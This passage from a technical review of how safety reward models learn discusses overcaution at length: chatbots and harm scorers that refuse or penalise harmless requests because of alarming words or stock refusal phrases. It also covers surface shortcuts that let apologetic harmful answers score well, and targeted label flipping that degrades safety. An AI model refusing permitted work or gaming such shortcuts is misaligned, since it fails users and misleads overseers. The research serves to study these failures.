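| Answer | Phrase-based model | Harm-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with the phrase | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful answer with an apology | 2.0 | −2.0 |
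| Harmless answer without the phrase | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer without the phrase | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The phrase-based model scores a harmful answer that contains an apology at 2.0, above a harmless answer without one at 0.

Training would favour the models that rely more on whichever feature has the stronger signal. In the simplest case, both weights start at zero, and each training step raises a weight in proportion to the strength of its feature's signal inside the model. If the signal for the phrase is k times as strong as the signal for harm, its weight grows k times as fast. Each feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its signal, so the phrase contributes k² times as much as harm. A k of about 2.2 is enough to produce the split of 0.5 and 2.5. The phrase is probably easier to detect than harm, because refusals tend to use a few stock phrases while harm takes many forms.

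### Pairs that would separate harm from wording

Several kinds of pair would tell the two models apart.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Phrase-based model | Harm-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no phrase | Harmful, no phrase | a | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Refusal with phrase | Harmful, with phrase | a | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless, no phrase | Harmful, with phrase | a − b | −2.0 | 2.0 |
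| Helpful answer to a harmless request | Needless refusal with phrase | −b | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The two models differ most clearly on pairs in which a harmless answer without the phrase is chosen over a harmful answer with it, because they rank those answers in opposite orders. The phrase-based model gives the correct label a probability of 0.12, so the loss gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.88, compared with 0.047 for an ordinary pair. These pairs push b down, while ordinary pairs push it up. The two effects balance when about 5 per cent of the pairs are of this kind, so a developer would not need to rebuild the whole dataset.

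Pairs in which the rejected answer is a needless refusal are easier to find, and Liu and colleagues included some in Skywork's data. These pairs lower b only if the reward model gives the refusal phrase the same reward for every request. The model could instead learn to reward the phrase only when a request looks harmful. These pairs would not correct that, and RewardBench would not detect it.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a method that needs no new preference pairs. The method measures features such as length, sentiment and flattery in each answer and uses those measurements when training the reward model. It can correct only for features that the developer thought to measure.

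### Models that score well for the wrong reason

The same ambiguity has caused failures in simulated robots, where researchers can check the learned reward against the true one. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on about 52,000 pairs of robot movements. In one task, a robot fed a patient with a spoon. The learned reward ranked 97.6 per cent of new pairs correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded in only 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 99 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Most of the movements in the data approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour moving the spoon in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

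Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found in *Safer or Luckier?* that apologetic wording also swayed most of the 11 language models they tested as safety judges. If 80 per cent of the safe answers in a test apologise, a judge may agree with human raters because it recognises apologies rather than safety. Judges that agreed more with people did not necessarily resist apologetic wording better. Feng, Zang and colleagues found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) that safety classifiers, which label answers harmful or harmless and are not reward models, also rely on refusal wording. In the WildGuardMix dataset, every refusal of a harmful request had the label "unharmful".

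There is less evidence for reward models. The disclaimers in the edited slur-generator guide may have raised its score in this way, but this is one example, and it has other possible explanations.

### SAFER: looking for safety features inside a reward model

Scores alone can't show which features produced them, so Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked inside two small reward models. They had built these from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and trained them on about 102,000 pairs from WildGuardMix and PKU-SafeRLHF, another public collection of safety preference data.

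Each layer of a reward model represents an answer's text as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually mixes several ideas. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network trained to reconstruct this list by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Here it could use only 64 of the dictionary's 16,384 features at a time, a limit that encourages each feature to represent one recognisable idea.

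For each feature, Shi and colleagues added up its activity over all the chosen answers (h₊) and over all the rejected ones (h₋), and calculated

contrast = (h₊ − h₋) / (h₊ + h₋ + C)

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. Features with a positive contrast are more active in chosen answers, and those with a negative contrast in rejected answers. GPT-4o then rated the features with the strongest contrasts for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that got the top rating.

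These features give each preference pair a score of its own. Let Φ be an answer's total activity on the positive features minus its total activity on the negative ones. Then

pair score = Φ(chosen) / tokens in chosen − Φ(rejected) / tokens in rejected

If a 50-token refusal has a Φ of 20 and a 400-token harmful guide has a Φ of −80, the pair scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Because the formula divides each Φ by its answer's length, a short answer that does little besides refuse can raise the pair score considerably.

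Shi and colleagues tested whether the score identifies the pairs that matter by reversing the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, or removing the lowest-scoring ones, and then training new reward models. They evaluated these models on RewardBench's safety and chat sections. For comparison, they also changed randomly chosen pairs and the pairs with the largest margins.

| Change to the training data | Safety, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 1B | Chat, 3B |
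|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| 0.5% reversed, highest pair scores | 83.1% | 86.9% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| 5% reversed, highest pair scores | 71.8% | 75.1% | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| 5% reversed, largest margins | 77.7% | 81.1% | 57.5% | 54.5% |
| 5% reversed, at random | 92.8% | 93.9% | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| 4% removed, lowest pair scores | 94.2% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| 4% removed, at random | 93.0% | 94.3% | 91.1% | 92.7% |

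Reversing a targeted 0.5 per cent of the labels, about 510 pairs, made the smaller model fail 68 more of the 740 safety tests. Reversing ten times as many at random had almost no effect on safety. The targeted errors all fell on the features that the model used to recognise safe answers, whereas the random ones were scattered. The share of wrong labels in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do. A few hundred pairs could matter if annotators all made the same mistake about one kind of hateful request.

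Removing pairs helped much less, giving 12 to 14 more correct answers out of 740. Of the five shares the researchers tried, removing 4 per cent worked best. They think that removing more also discards rare borderline cases that the model needs.

The 32 features mix unsafe content with refusals, which the worked example tries to separate, because GPT-4o was told to give the top rating to features for "unsafe content or refusal". One of them, by GPT-4o's description, responds to refusals to give illegal guidance. Reversing the labels on standard refusals would lower the safety score whether the model had learned to penalise harm or to reward refusal phrases, particularly on a test where most of the right answers are refusals. A lower score therefore does not show that these reward models understand harm.

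The printed examples also show why removing low-scoring pairs could make the confusion worse. In one, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen answer gives writing advice and the rejected one refuses, as though the user wanted to poison somebody. The label is right, but the pair scores −1.39 for a feature about avoiding harmful stereotypes. If such pairs also score low overall, the method discards pairs that teach a model not to reward needless refusals. Other low-scoring pairs should be removed, such as one in which the chosen answer helps the user exploit a stranger's personal data and the rejected answer advises against it.

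Shi and colleagues also changed one feature directly. Multiplying its activity by five raised the scores of chosen answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary ones. This shows that the feature affects the score, mostly in safety pairs. They take it as evidence that the feature is a real safety mechanism and not a chance correlate. But the feature's description covers refusals as well as the promotion of peace, and a plain detector of refusal phrases would behave the same way, since such phrases are rare in ordinary chat.

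### The same content in two dialects

Dialect is a surface feature that researchers can change while keeping most of the meaning. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues used 17 reward models to score the same texts in White Mainstream English and African American Language, which Barnhart and colleagues call African American English. They took 1,843 non-programming pairs from RewardBench and translated the requests and both answers into African American Language using grammar and spelling rules.

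All 17 models ranked fewer pairs correctly in African American Language. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, or about 74 pairs, with drops ranging from 1 to 7 points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

A fixed penalty for the dialect cannot explain this loss. If the score had a third term, −c × dialect, both answers in a translated pair would lose c, because both are in the same dialect, and the margin would stay the same. The reward models must have become worse at detecting what distinguished the answers. Mire and colleagues suggest that preference datasets contain too little African American Language, and results from a dialect classifier support this. Translation could also disguise a refusal phrase, though nobody has tested this explanation. If the phrase-based model no longer recognised the phrase, its margin would fall from 3.0 to 0.5, and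 its confidence in the refusal from 95 to 62 per cent.

The individual errors included both wrongly preferred answers and wrongly preferred refusals. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model preferred the refusal in the mainstream version but preferred an answer that gave out a PIN in the translated one. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, another model preferred sympathetic advice in the mainstream version but a refusal in the translated one. The 4-point loss covers every type of task in the sample, so it doesn't show how the models would rank answers to hateful requests.

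Mire and colleagues compared the scores that reward models gave the same text in mainstream English and in African American Language. On the translated RewardBench answers, every model scored the mainstream version higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear preference.

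Both tests have flaws. The human-written texts were mostly social media posts without a request, so the researchers had to score them as answers to an empty prompt. The machine translations fit the usual format better but read less naturally. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect had rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, and one translated answer has "uploat" for "upload". Zang and colleagues found that ordinary changes in wording also lower a reward model's confidence, so some of the apparent bias may come from lower scores for odd text of any kind. The results are better evidence that reward models lose accuracy on translated text than that they generally score the dialect lower.

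The reward models also preferred answers in mainstream English when the request was in African American Language, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. It isn't obvious that they should do otherwise. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect, and argue that speakers should decide whether chatbots use it.

### Explanations that name a stereotype

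A moderator who asks why a joke is racist needs an answer that names the stereotype behind it. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) argue in *HARM* that reward models give such answers lower scores. They started with 30,899 social media posts that people had labelled for offensiveness, target group and stereotype. Four language models then explained each post three times. They were first given only the post, then also the offensiveness label, and finally the target group and stereotype as well.

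Vecchi and colleagues scored the explanations with two reward models, ArmoRM and URM, and asked crowdworkers to rank a sample covering 200 cases. The figures below are for offensive posts.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | URM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label given, preferred to post only | 55.1% | 50.3% | 48% |
| Stereotype given, preferred to post only | 34.4% | 24.7% | 60% |
| Stereotype given, preferred to label given | 28.2% | 22.9% | 59% |

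People weakly preferred the explanations that named the stereotype, while the reward models clearly scored them lower. Only 21 per cent of the human rankings put all three explanations in the expected order, when random ranking would give 17 per cent, and the researchers had to discard 257 of the 600 ratings for poor quality.

The reward models' scores may also have been reasonable in some cases. One post is a mild joke about a pastor who takes the phrase "I feel you" too literally. The post is harmless wordplay according to the explanation based on the post alone, but portrays Christian leaders as sexual predators according to the fullest one. ArmoRM gave the first explanation 0.15 and the second 0.04. A reader who did not know what the annotators had written might also think the second explanation read too much into the joke.

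In a more direct test, Vecchi and colleagues rewrote explanations in vaguer language, keeping the verdict but removing the stereotype. They report that ArmoRM's scores rose by an average of 37 per cent, but percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. In the four examples they print, the scores rose by between 24 and 1,762 per cent, but the absolute increases are all between 0.02 and 0.05. The rise in all four supports their argument, although the vaguer versions are also shorter, which might have affected the scores.

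ArmoRM rates an answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, then combines the ratings. When Vecchi and colleagues trained a new combination of the same ratings, with only 21 adjustable numbers, it scored the stereotype-based explanation above the post-only one in 81.9 per cent of cases, up from 34.4. The ratings therefore already differed between the explanations, but ArmoRM's original weighting penalised those differences. However, the new weights were trained on the expected order itself, and a more elaborate version gave extra weight to complexity, so it may partly have learned to favour complicated text, which would be another surface feature.

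### How reacting to words causes opposite errors

A reward model that relies on surface features can both penalise explanations of hatred and fail to penalise hatred itself. Suppose it subtracts 2 points whenever an answer contains an offensive term or names a stereotype, regardless of how the answer uses it.

| Answer | Contains the words | Harmful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of why a joke is racist | Yes | No | −2 |
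| Crude racist joke | Yes | Yes | −2 |
| Vague remark about respect | No | No | 0 |
| Polite argument that a group is inferior | No | Yes | 0 |

This model scores the crude joke and the vague remark correctly, but it wrongly penalises the explanation and fails to penalise the polite argument. If the two formed a preference pair, it would score the polite argument higher. Raising the penalty from 2 to 4 would lower the explanation's score further and leave the polite argument's score unchanged. Like the polite argument, the published slur-generator guide is harmful but contains no slurs.

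ArmoRM has made both kinds of error. It gave lower scores to explanations that named stereotypes, and in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's test it failed to score the safe answer higher in about a quarter of the discrimination pairs. These errors appeared in different tests, and nobody has shown that they share a cause. Chatbots that refuse harmless requests after safety tuning may do so for a similar reason, reacting to alarming words in the request.

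To discourage reward models from relying on surface features, the data would need pairs in which both answers use the same words for different purposes. For example, the chosen answer could quote a stereotype to explain it, while the rejected answer endorses it in the same words. A penalty on those words alone would lower both scores equally, so the reward model would have to use the rest of each answer to tell them apart.

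### Training on harm with the wording balanced

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found that reward models can learn a preference about harm from pairs that are alike in style, which they could not do if they responded only to surface features. To see whether the preference would spread, they further trained each of two leading reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful answer was marked as chosen.

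The harmful medical answers were similar to the sound ones in length and hedging. They averaged 221 tokens and 5.8 hedging words (such as "might" or "usually"), compared with 235 tokens and 5.9 for the sound answers. The users in the prompts stated no plans or beliefs, so neither answer could score higher by agreeing with them. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 799 test pairs, so the reward models are unlikely to have simply learned one writer's style.

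Before this training, the Llama-based model never scored a harmful answer above the sound one. After training on medical advice it did so in 87.6 per cent of test pairs, and after training on financial advice it did so in 97.6 per cent. Both figures include subjects outside the training data, such as law and home repairs. To check whether a new preference about style would have the same effect, Puri and Prakash trained the same model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer one was chosen. That version preferred the harmful answer in only 9.5 per cent of test pairs, even though the chosen answers in its training data were longer and more hedged than the rejected ones.

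The published measurements show how the scores changed. A reward model's last layer computes

score = |w| × |h| × cos(angle between w and h)

where h is the list of numbers that represents the answer at its final token, w is a list of weights, and the bars stand for length. The lengths hardly changed, staying at about 0.99 for w and 145 for h, so the angle did almost all the work. Before training, the average cosine was 0.209 for sound answers and −0.049 for harmful ones, which gives scores of 30.1 and −7.0. The other scores below follow in the same way.

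| Version of the Llama-based model | Sound answer | Harmful answer | Lead of sound answer | Harmful answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 30.1 | −7.0 | 37.1 | 0% |
| Trained on politeness | 0.1 | −2.9 | 3.0 | 9.5% |
| Trained on harmful medical advice | 0.0 | 2.6 | −2.6 | 87.6% |
| Trained on harmful financial advice | −0.8 | 2.8 | −3.6 | 97.6% |

The politeness training kept most rankings correct but cut the margin by which sound answers outscored harmful ones from 37.1 to 3.0. Part of this drop came from a general shrinking of the score scale, since the spread of scores on RewardBench 2 also fell by a factor of three to six. Even so, training on a harmless style preference left the model much closer to preferring harmful answers.

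This is good evidence that reward models can learn from the harmfulness of content when wording gives them little help, but it does not show that they rely on content when wording would be enough. Both answers in these pairs gave advice and neither refused, so the models could not use the refusal phrase from the worked example as a shortcut. Some differences in style may also have remained, and Puri and Prakash note that the harmful answers tended to be more reassuring. These pairs tested bad advice, and reward models may respond differently to hateful content.

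The retrained models also did surprisingly well on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where the right answer is a refusal. The two Llama-based versions scored 89.8 and 85.3 per cent, down from 96.3, although both now usually preferred harmful advice. Puri and Prakash conclude that the models had learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. The worked example suggests another possible explanation. If training changed a from 0.5 to −0.5 and left b at 2.5, the model would prefer harmful answers whenever neither answer refused, but a refusal would still outscore a compliant answer by 2.0. Comparing harmful and harmless answers to the same hateful requests, using harmless answers that contain no refusal phrase, would help to show which explanation is right.

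## Safety-Tuned LLaMAs: a harm scorer trained on one kind of question

In 2023, public safety data contained few good answers to harmful requests. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, wanted to know how many such answers an open chatbot had to be trained on before it stopped following malicious instructions. They considered using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, but it had too few reasonable refusals, so they made their own dataset.

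Bianchi and colleagues drew 2,000 questions at random from Anthropic's red-team conversations. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a safe answer to each question, usually a refusal, and also turned the question into an instruction. They then trained three open models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 of the safety examples. Each safety example gave the model a single answer to imitate, so this training used neither preference pairs nor a reward model.

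Safety-Tuned LLaMAs also tested MPT-7b-chat, whose training mixture included the older Helpful and Harmless set, to see what that data would have done. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, MPT's answers to malicious instructions averaged 1.65, compared with 1.22 for LLaMA 7B trained with 500 of the new examples. MPT often replied that it had not understood the question, as the chosen answers in the Helpful and Harmless set often do. The two chatbots differ in much more than their safety data, so the gap in scores is weak evidence on its own.

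### A few hundred refusals, and then too many

Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers read. Harm began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. All three measures showed this: a harm scorer the researchers had trained, OpenAI's moderation tool, and comparisons by two of the authors, who did not know which model had written which answer. General ability hardly changed, with every safety-tuned version of LLaMA 7B staying within 1 percentage point of the original on three standard question-answering tests.

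The researchers built the tests' 178 hateful instructions from an expert-written collection of hate speech and replies to it. They did not record which groups the instructions targeted, so the results can't show whether the training protected some groups better than others, a disparity that later audits found in other chatbots.

Over-refusal grew with the amount of safety data. Bianchi and colleagues measured it on 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. Some prompts use an alarming word innocently, as in a question about killing weeds, and 20 of the 50 mention discrimination in a way that makes no sense. When 2,000 of the training examples, about one in eleven, were safety examples, more than half of the chatbot's answers showed over-refusal. The standard error on 50 prompts is about 7 percentage points, so the exact share is uncertain, but the rise is too large to be chance.

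Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that sound alarming. Nearly every alarming prompt in the data came with a refusal, and nearly every helpful answer followed a bland prompt, so the chatbot could fit the data by refusing whenever it saw alarming words.

Over-refusal is now harder to attribute to training, because many providers run separate filters alongside their chatbots. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that refusal tests count a provider's blocks separately from the model's own refusals.

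### Questions, instructions and opinions

The form of the training prompts mattered as well as their number. Bianchi and colleagues trained some versions on the original red-team questions ("How do I…?") and others on the same requests rewritten as instructions ("Write a guide to…"). The versions trained on questions followed malicious instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Training on an even mixture of the two protected about as well as training on instructions alone.

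The ordinary training data may explain this, because it consisted of instructions followed by helpful answers. A chatbot that saw refusals only after questions could learn that instructions should be followed. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, found that refusals in 16 newer chatbots still depended partly on a request's grammatical form. Safety examples in a mixture of forms largely corrected this in a model they trained themselves.

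Bianchi and colleagues also reworded the hateful and controversial instructions as questions about the chatbot's opinion. Even the version trained without safety data answered these safely, usually by disagreeing with the hateful claim, but it argued for the same claim when told to.

Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, found a similar gap in eight more recent models. When asked directly whether a request involved misconduct, the models recognised 92 per cent of the improper requests. But they still helped with 66 per cent of the most covertly worded requests that they had recognised. Rewriting an instruction as a question about whether the act was acceptable raised refusals from 52 to 88 per cent.

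Part of that rise may come from how the question is phrased. When a user asks whether something is acceptable, "No, that would be wrong" is both a safe answer and a helpful one. An instruction to do the same thing makes the model choose between helping and refusing. Phrasing requests as questions in general has a smaller effect. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), six of eight chatbots refused unsafe requests more often when the requests were phrased as questions, but by only 1 to 13 percentage points.

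These chatbots had the information they needed to refuse but did not use it. Similarly, a reward model may recognise hateful content and still give it little weight in the score.

### Why the harm scorer rated helpful answers as harmful

The harm scorer was itself a small reward model, although a high score meant a more harmful answer. Bianchi and colleagues trained it on red-team conversations that workers had rated from 0 (no harmful answers) to 4 (strongly harmful). It learned to predict the rating by minimising

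loss = (score − rating)²

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss fixes the absolute level of the scores, so the scorer could in principle have separated acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

The harm scorer nevertheless rated answers to ordinary instructions, and to safe instructions about physical safety, as harmful. Bianchi and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which contained only red-team conversations.

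A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose the scorer registers two properties of an answer, whether it is harmful and whether it gives the user what they asked for:

score = a × harm + b × help

Each property is 1 if present and 0 if absent. When every request is malicious, an answer that does what the user asks is also harmful, and a refusal is neither compliant nor harmful. If workers rate compliant answers 4 and refusals 0, the data determine that a + b = 4 but not how the total is divided, as in the earlier example with harm and refusal phrases. If both weights start at zero and both properties are equally easy to detect, training raises them together until each is 2.

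| Answer | Harm | Help | Score, red-team data only | Score, ordinary answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a malicious request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compliant answer to a malicious request | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Helpful answer to an ordinary request | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The scorer in the fourth column fits its training data perfectly but still rates a good recipe or a clear explanation at half the maximum harm. If the data also includes ordinary helpful answers with a rating of 0, b must be 0, which leaves a = 4. The scorer then fits both kinds of data exactly, so it loses no accuracy on malicious requests.

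To fix the problem, the researchers took 2,000 helpful examples from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, rated them all 0 and trained a second scorer on the combined data. This scorer gave low scores to ordinary answers and to answers about safe physical actions, and it still rated the safety-tuned chatbots as less harmful than the original.

Training a chatbot against the first scorer would have pushed it to refuse ordinary requests. In the worked example, a helpful answer to an ordinary request loses 2 points and a refusal loses none. With β at 0.5, a chatbot that initially refused half of its ordinary requests would refuse 98 per cent of them after training. Bianchi and colleagues used the scorer only to measure harm, but even those measurements could be misleading, since a chatbot that refused more harmless requests would appear to be getting safer.

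The repaired scorer might still treat help as harm when a request looks like red-teaming, for example by marking a good explanation of a racist joke as harmful. All the added examples were ordinary requests, so the scorer could fit them by giving a low harm score whenever the request looks ordinary. The physical-safety result is somewhat reassuring, because each safe instruction in that test has an unsafe counterpart about the same situation, but few of those situations sound like a red-team attack. A stricter repair would include helpful answers to harmless requests that look hateful.

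Developers now often include both harmful and harmless prompts in the data from the start. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes reward-model pairs in which a safe answer ranks above an unsafe one for harmful prompts, and a helpful answer ranks above a needless refusal for safe prompts. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, reward a reasoning model for safe final answers on harmful prompts and for helpfulness on harmless ones, so that it does not learn to refuse everything. *SAVeR²* (2026) also uses a separate reward for harmless prompts, which the model receives for recognising that the prompt is harmless and then answering it.

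### A general reward model that preferred the safer chatbots

A reward model can also give safe answers higher scores without any safety preference data. Bianchi and colleagues used a general-purpose reward model from the OpenAssistant project to compare their safety-tuned chatbots' answers to each instruction with those from LLaMA without safety data. On every safety set, including the hateful instructions, the safety-tuned chatbots' answers scored higher more often. On ordinary instructions, the original model's answers scored higher slightly more often, but the result was close to chance.

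This is a counterexample to failures such as UltraRM's on RewardBench. OpenAssistant trained its reward model on comparisons of web-based answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, none collected to teach safety. Judgments about general quality apparently carried over to harmful requests, at least for these chatbots.

It is less clear what carried over. According to the model's documentation page, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, it picked the better answer in 61.1 per cent of the web comparisons and 72.2 per cent of the summaries, but in 99.9 per cent of the synthetic pairs. The developers think a surface pattern probably reveals the better answer in the synthetic set. The safety-tuned chatbots had learned their refusals from GPT-3.5-turbo, so their answers may have been more polished as well as safer. If the reward model had learned to score polished answers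 higher, it would have favoured them for that reason.

The win rates also don't measure how far apart the scores were, so they don't show how strongly training with this reward model would move a policy towards refusing. The compared answers came from two chatbots, so some of the losing answers may have been poor in ways unrelated to harm.

### Separating the refusal from the reasons for it

Most of the safe answers that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote for Bianchi and colleagues open with a stock statement that the chatbot can't help, then explain what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) counted 1,922 answers of this form among the 2,163 in the dataset and tested whether the opening statement was a cause of over-refusal.

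Kim and Kim took 256 of the safety examples and used a language model to rewrite the answers in several versions, changing as little else as possible. One version kept the statement and the reasons, one kept only the statement, and one kept only the reasons. A reasons-only answer still declines, since it tells the user the act is illegal or cruel and gives no help with it. They trained four base models on each version together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful prompts from two tests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from XSTest and a similar test, OKTest.

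| Model | Safety answers in training | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, MaliciousInstruct | Complied, XSTest (harmless) | Complied, OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement and reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement and reasons | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | Reasons only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |
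| Gemma 2 9B | Statement and reasons | 1% | 3% | 44% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reasons only | 0% | 3% | 68% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Statement and reasons | 2% | 2% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Reasons only | 3% | 3% | 65% | 76% |

Dropping the statement raised compliance with harmless prompts by 18 to 32 percentage points. Training on the statement alone gave results much closer to those from the combined version than to those from the reasons alone. The versions ranked in the same order with larger models and with up to 2,048 safety examples.

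Safety may have fallen slightly. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2 to 6 per cent for Llama and from 0 to 6 per cent for Mistral. When GPT-5.1 judged the same answers, the two versions never differed by more than 3 points on either harmful test, and neither was consistently safer. An answer that gives reasons without openly refusing is probably harder to classify, which could explain some of the disagreement between judges. On four further tests, which included prompts designed to get around safety training, the reasons-only versions complied about as often as the combined ones, at 20 against 21 per cent for Llama and 15 against 16 per cent for Mistral.

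Reasons helped more when they mentioned the specific request. Llama complied with 80 per cent of the XSTest prompts after training on such reasons, compared with 66 per cent after training on reasons that referred only to "this kind of behavior". But specific reasons were also associated with slightly more compliance on harmful prompts, which reached 8 per cent for Mistral on MaliciousInstruct.

Length does not explain the benefit. When Kim and Kim cut the reasons to a single sentence, about as long as the refusal statement, compliance with harmless prompts stayed well above that of the statement-only models. The statement's fixed position and wording seem to matter more. Moving the statement from the beginning of the answer to the end raised Llama's compliance on XSTest from 39 to 60 per cent, and using 15 different phrasings raised it to 55 per cent.

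Starting every reasons-only answer with "Thank you for asking!" had almost the same effect as adding the refusal statement, even though the phrase doesn't refuse anything. Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 71 to 44 per cent. A fixed opening probably lets the model decide whether to refuse just by choosing its first word, which it can do from a few alarming words in the prompt. To check what the models reacted to, Kim and Kim blanked out one word of a prompt at a time and measured how the model's uncertainty about its first word changed. The reasons-only model depended mainly on words that carried the meaning in 78 of 79 XSTest prompts. The model trained with refusal statements did so in 7, and in 48 it depended on an isolated alarming word.

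They also tried to create such a dependence deliberately. In each of five versions of the data, the refusal statement appeared only in answers to prompts containing one chosen word, such as "steal" or "money". Compliance with harmless prompts containing that word then fell by 6 to 24 points from the reasons-only level. The largest drop was for "money", but compliance on those prompts fell from 60 to 42 per cent even when the statement was attached to a different word, so only the last 6 points, or 3 prompts out of 50, are specific to "money". Still, for each of the five words, compliance was lowest with the version that targeted it.

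Kim and Kim trained chatbots on example answers and did not test a reward model, but their reasons-only answers could serve as the harmless answers without refusal phrases needed in the two-feature example. A chatbot trained on them could still lose the benefit in the next stage if the reward model had already learned to favour refusal phrases. The reward model would then score reasons-only answers below stock refusals, and the chatbot would learn to use the phrases again.

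## Safe RLHF: a separate score for harm

Most reward models combine helpfulness and harm in a single number. In 2023, a team at Peking University separated them, using a reward model to score how helpful an answer is and a cost model to score how harmful it is. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the data, and *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the training method. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a second dataset, published later, with more detailed labels.

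### Two rankings and a safety label

Annotators first check each question and answer together against a list of harms. In BeaverTails, the list has 14 categories, including hate speech and discrimination, and an answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. The annotators then rank the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must come above every unsafe one.

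Under the guidelines, an answer to a prejudiced question is unsafe unless it rebuts, opposes or discourages the prejudice, so merely agreeing with an antisemitic claim is unsafe. A bare refusal is safe, but an answer that adds guidance, facts or moral reasons ranks as safer. The ranking therefore favours thoughtful replies, which were rare among the chosen answers in Anthropic's data.

Annotators rank helpfulness without considering harm. Under the guidelines, the more detailed answer to a request for racist speech counts as the more helpful one. Annotators who follow them would rank a working slur generator above a refusal, and the reward model would learn to do the same. Only the cost model can then protect against such answers.

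| | BeaverTails (2023) | PKU-SafeRLHF (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Answers with a safety label | 99,734 | 265,000 |
| Compared pairs | 361,903 | 166,800 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | None | 3 |

In BeaverTails, an average of 3.34 workers labelled each answer. They agreed on 81.7 per cent of the safety labels, but on only 62.4 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.9 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons. If they had chosen at random, with the same proportions of safe and unsafe labels, they would have agreed on about 51 per cent of the labels and 50 per cent of the comparisons. Agreement was therefore 63 per cent of the way from chance to perfect on the labels, but only 22 per cent of the way on the harmlessness comparisons.

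This counts against the usual argument that people find it easier to compare answers than to judge them one at a time. But many of the comparisons may have been close, since both answers usually came from the same chatbot.

Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. In a test by Dai and colleagues, agreement was 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when annotators gave one overall preference.

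The 2025 dataset has separate categories for insults and discrimination, and grades unsafe answers as minor, moderate or severe. A single negative remark about a group in an informal setting is minor, while organised online hate speech that could incite racial violence is severe. A slur generator is hard to place on this scale because the harm depends on who uses it and how widely. The cost model's loss uses only the safe and unsafe labels, not the grades. Ji, Hong and colleagues used the grades to train a separate moderation model, which correctly graded only 47 per cent of the answers with minor harm.

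Annotators for this dataset saw GPT-4's label and reasoning before giving their own. They agreed with the model 82.3 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 may have influenced them, so this is not an independent check.

### How the cost model gets a zero point

The cost model gives each answer a cost c, where a higher number means more harm. For a pair in which annotators ranked one answer as more harmful than the other, Dai and colleagues minimise

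loss = log(1 + exp(c_less − c_more)) + log(1 + exp(−s_more × c_more)) + log(1 + exp(−s_less × c_less))

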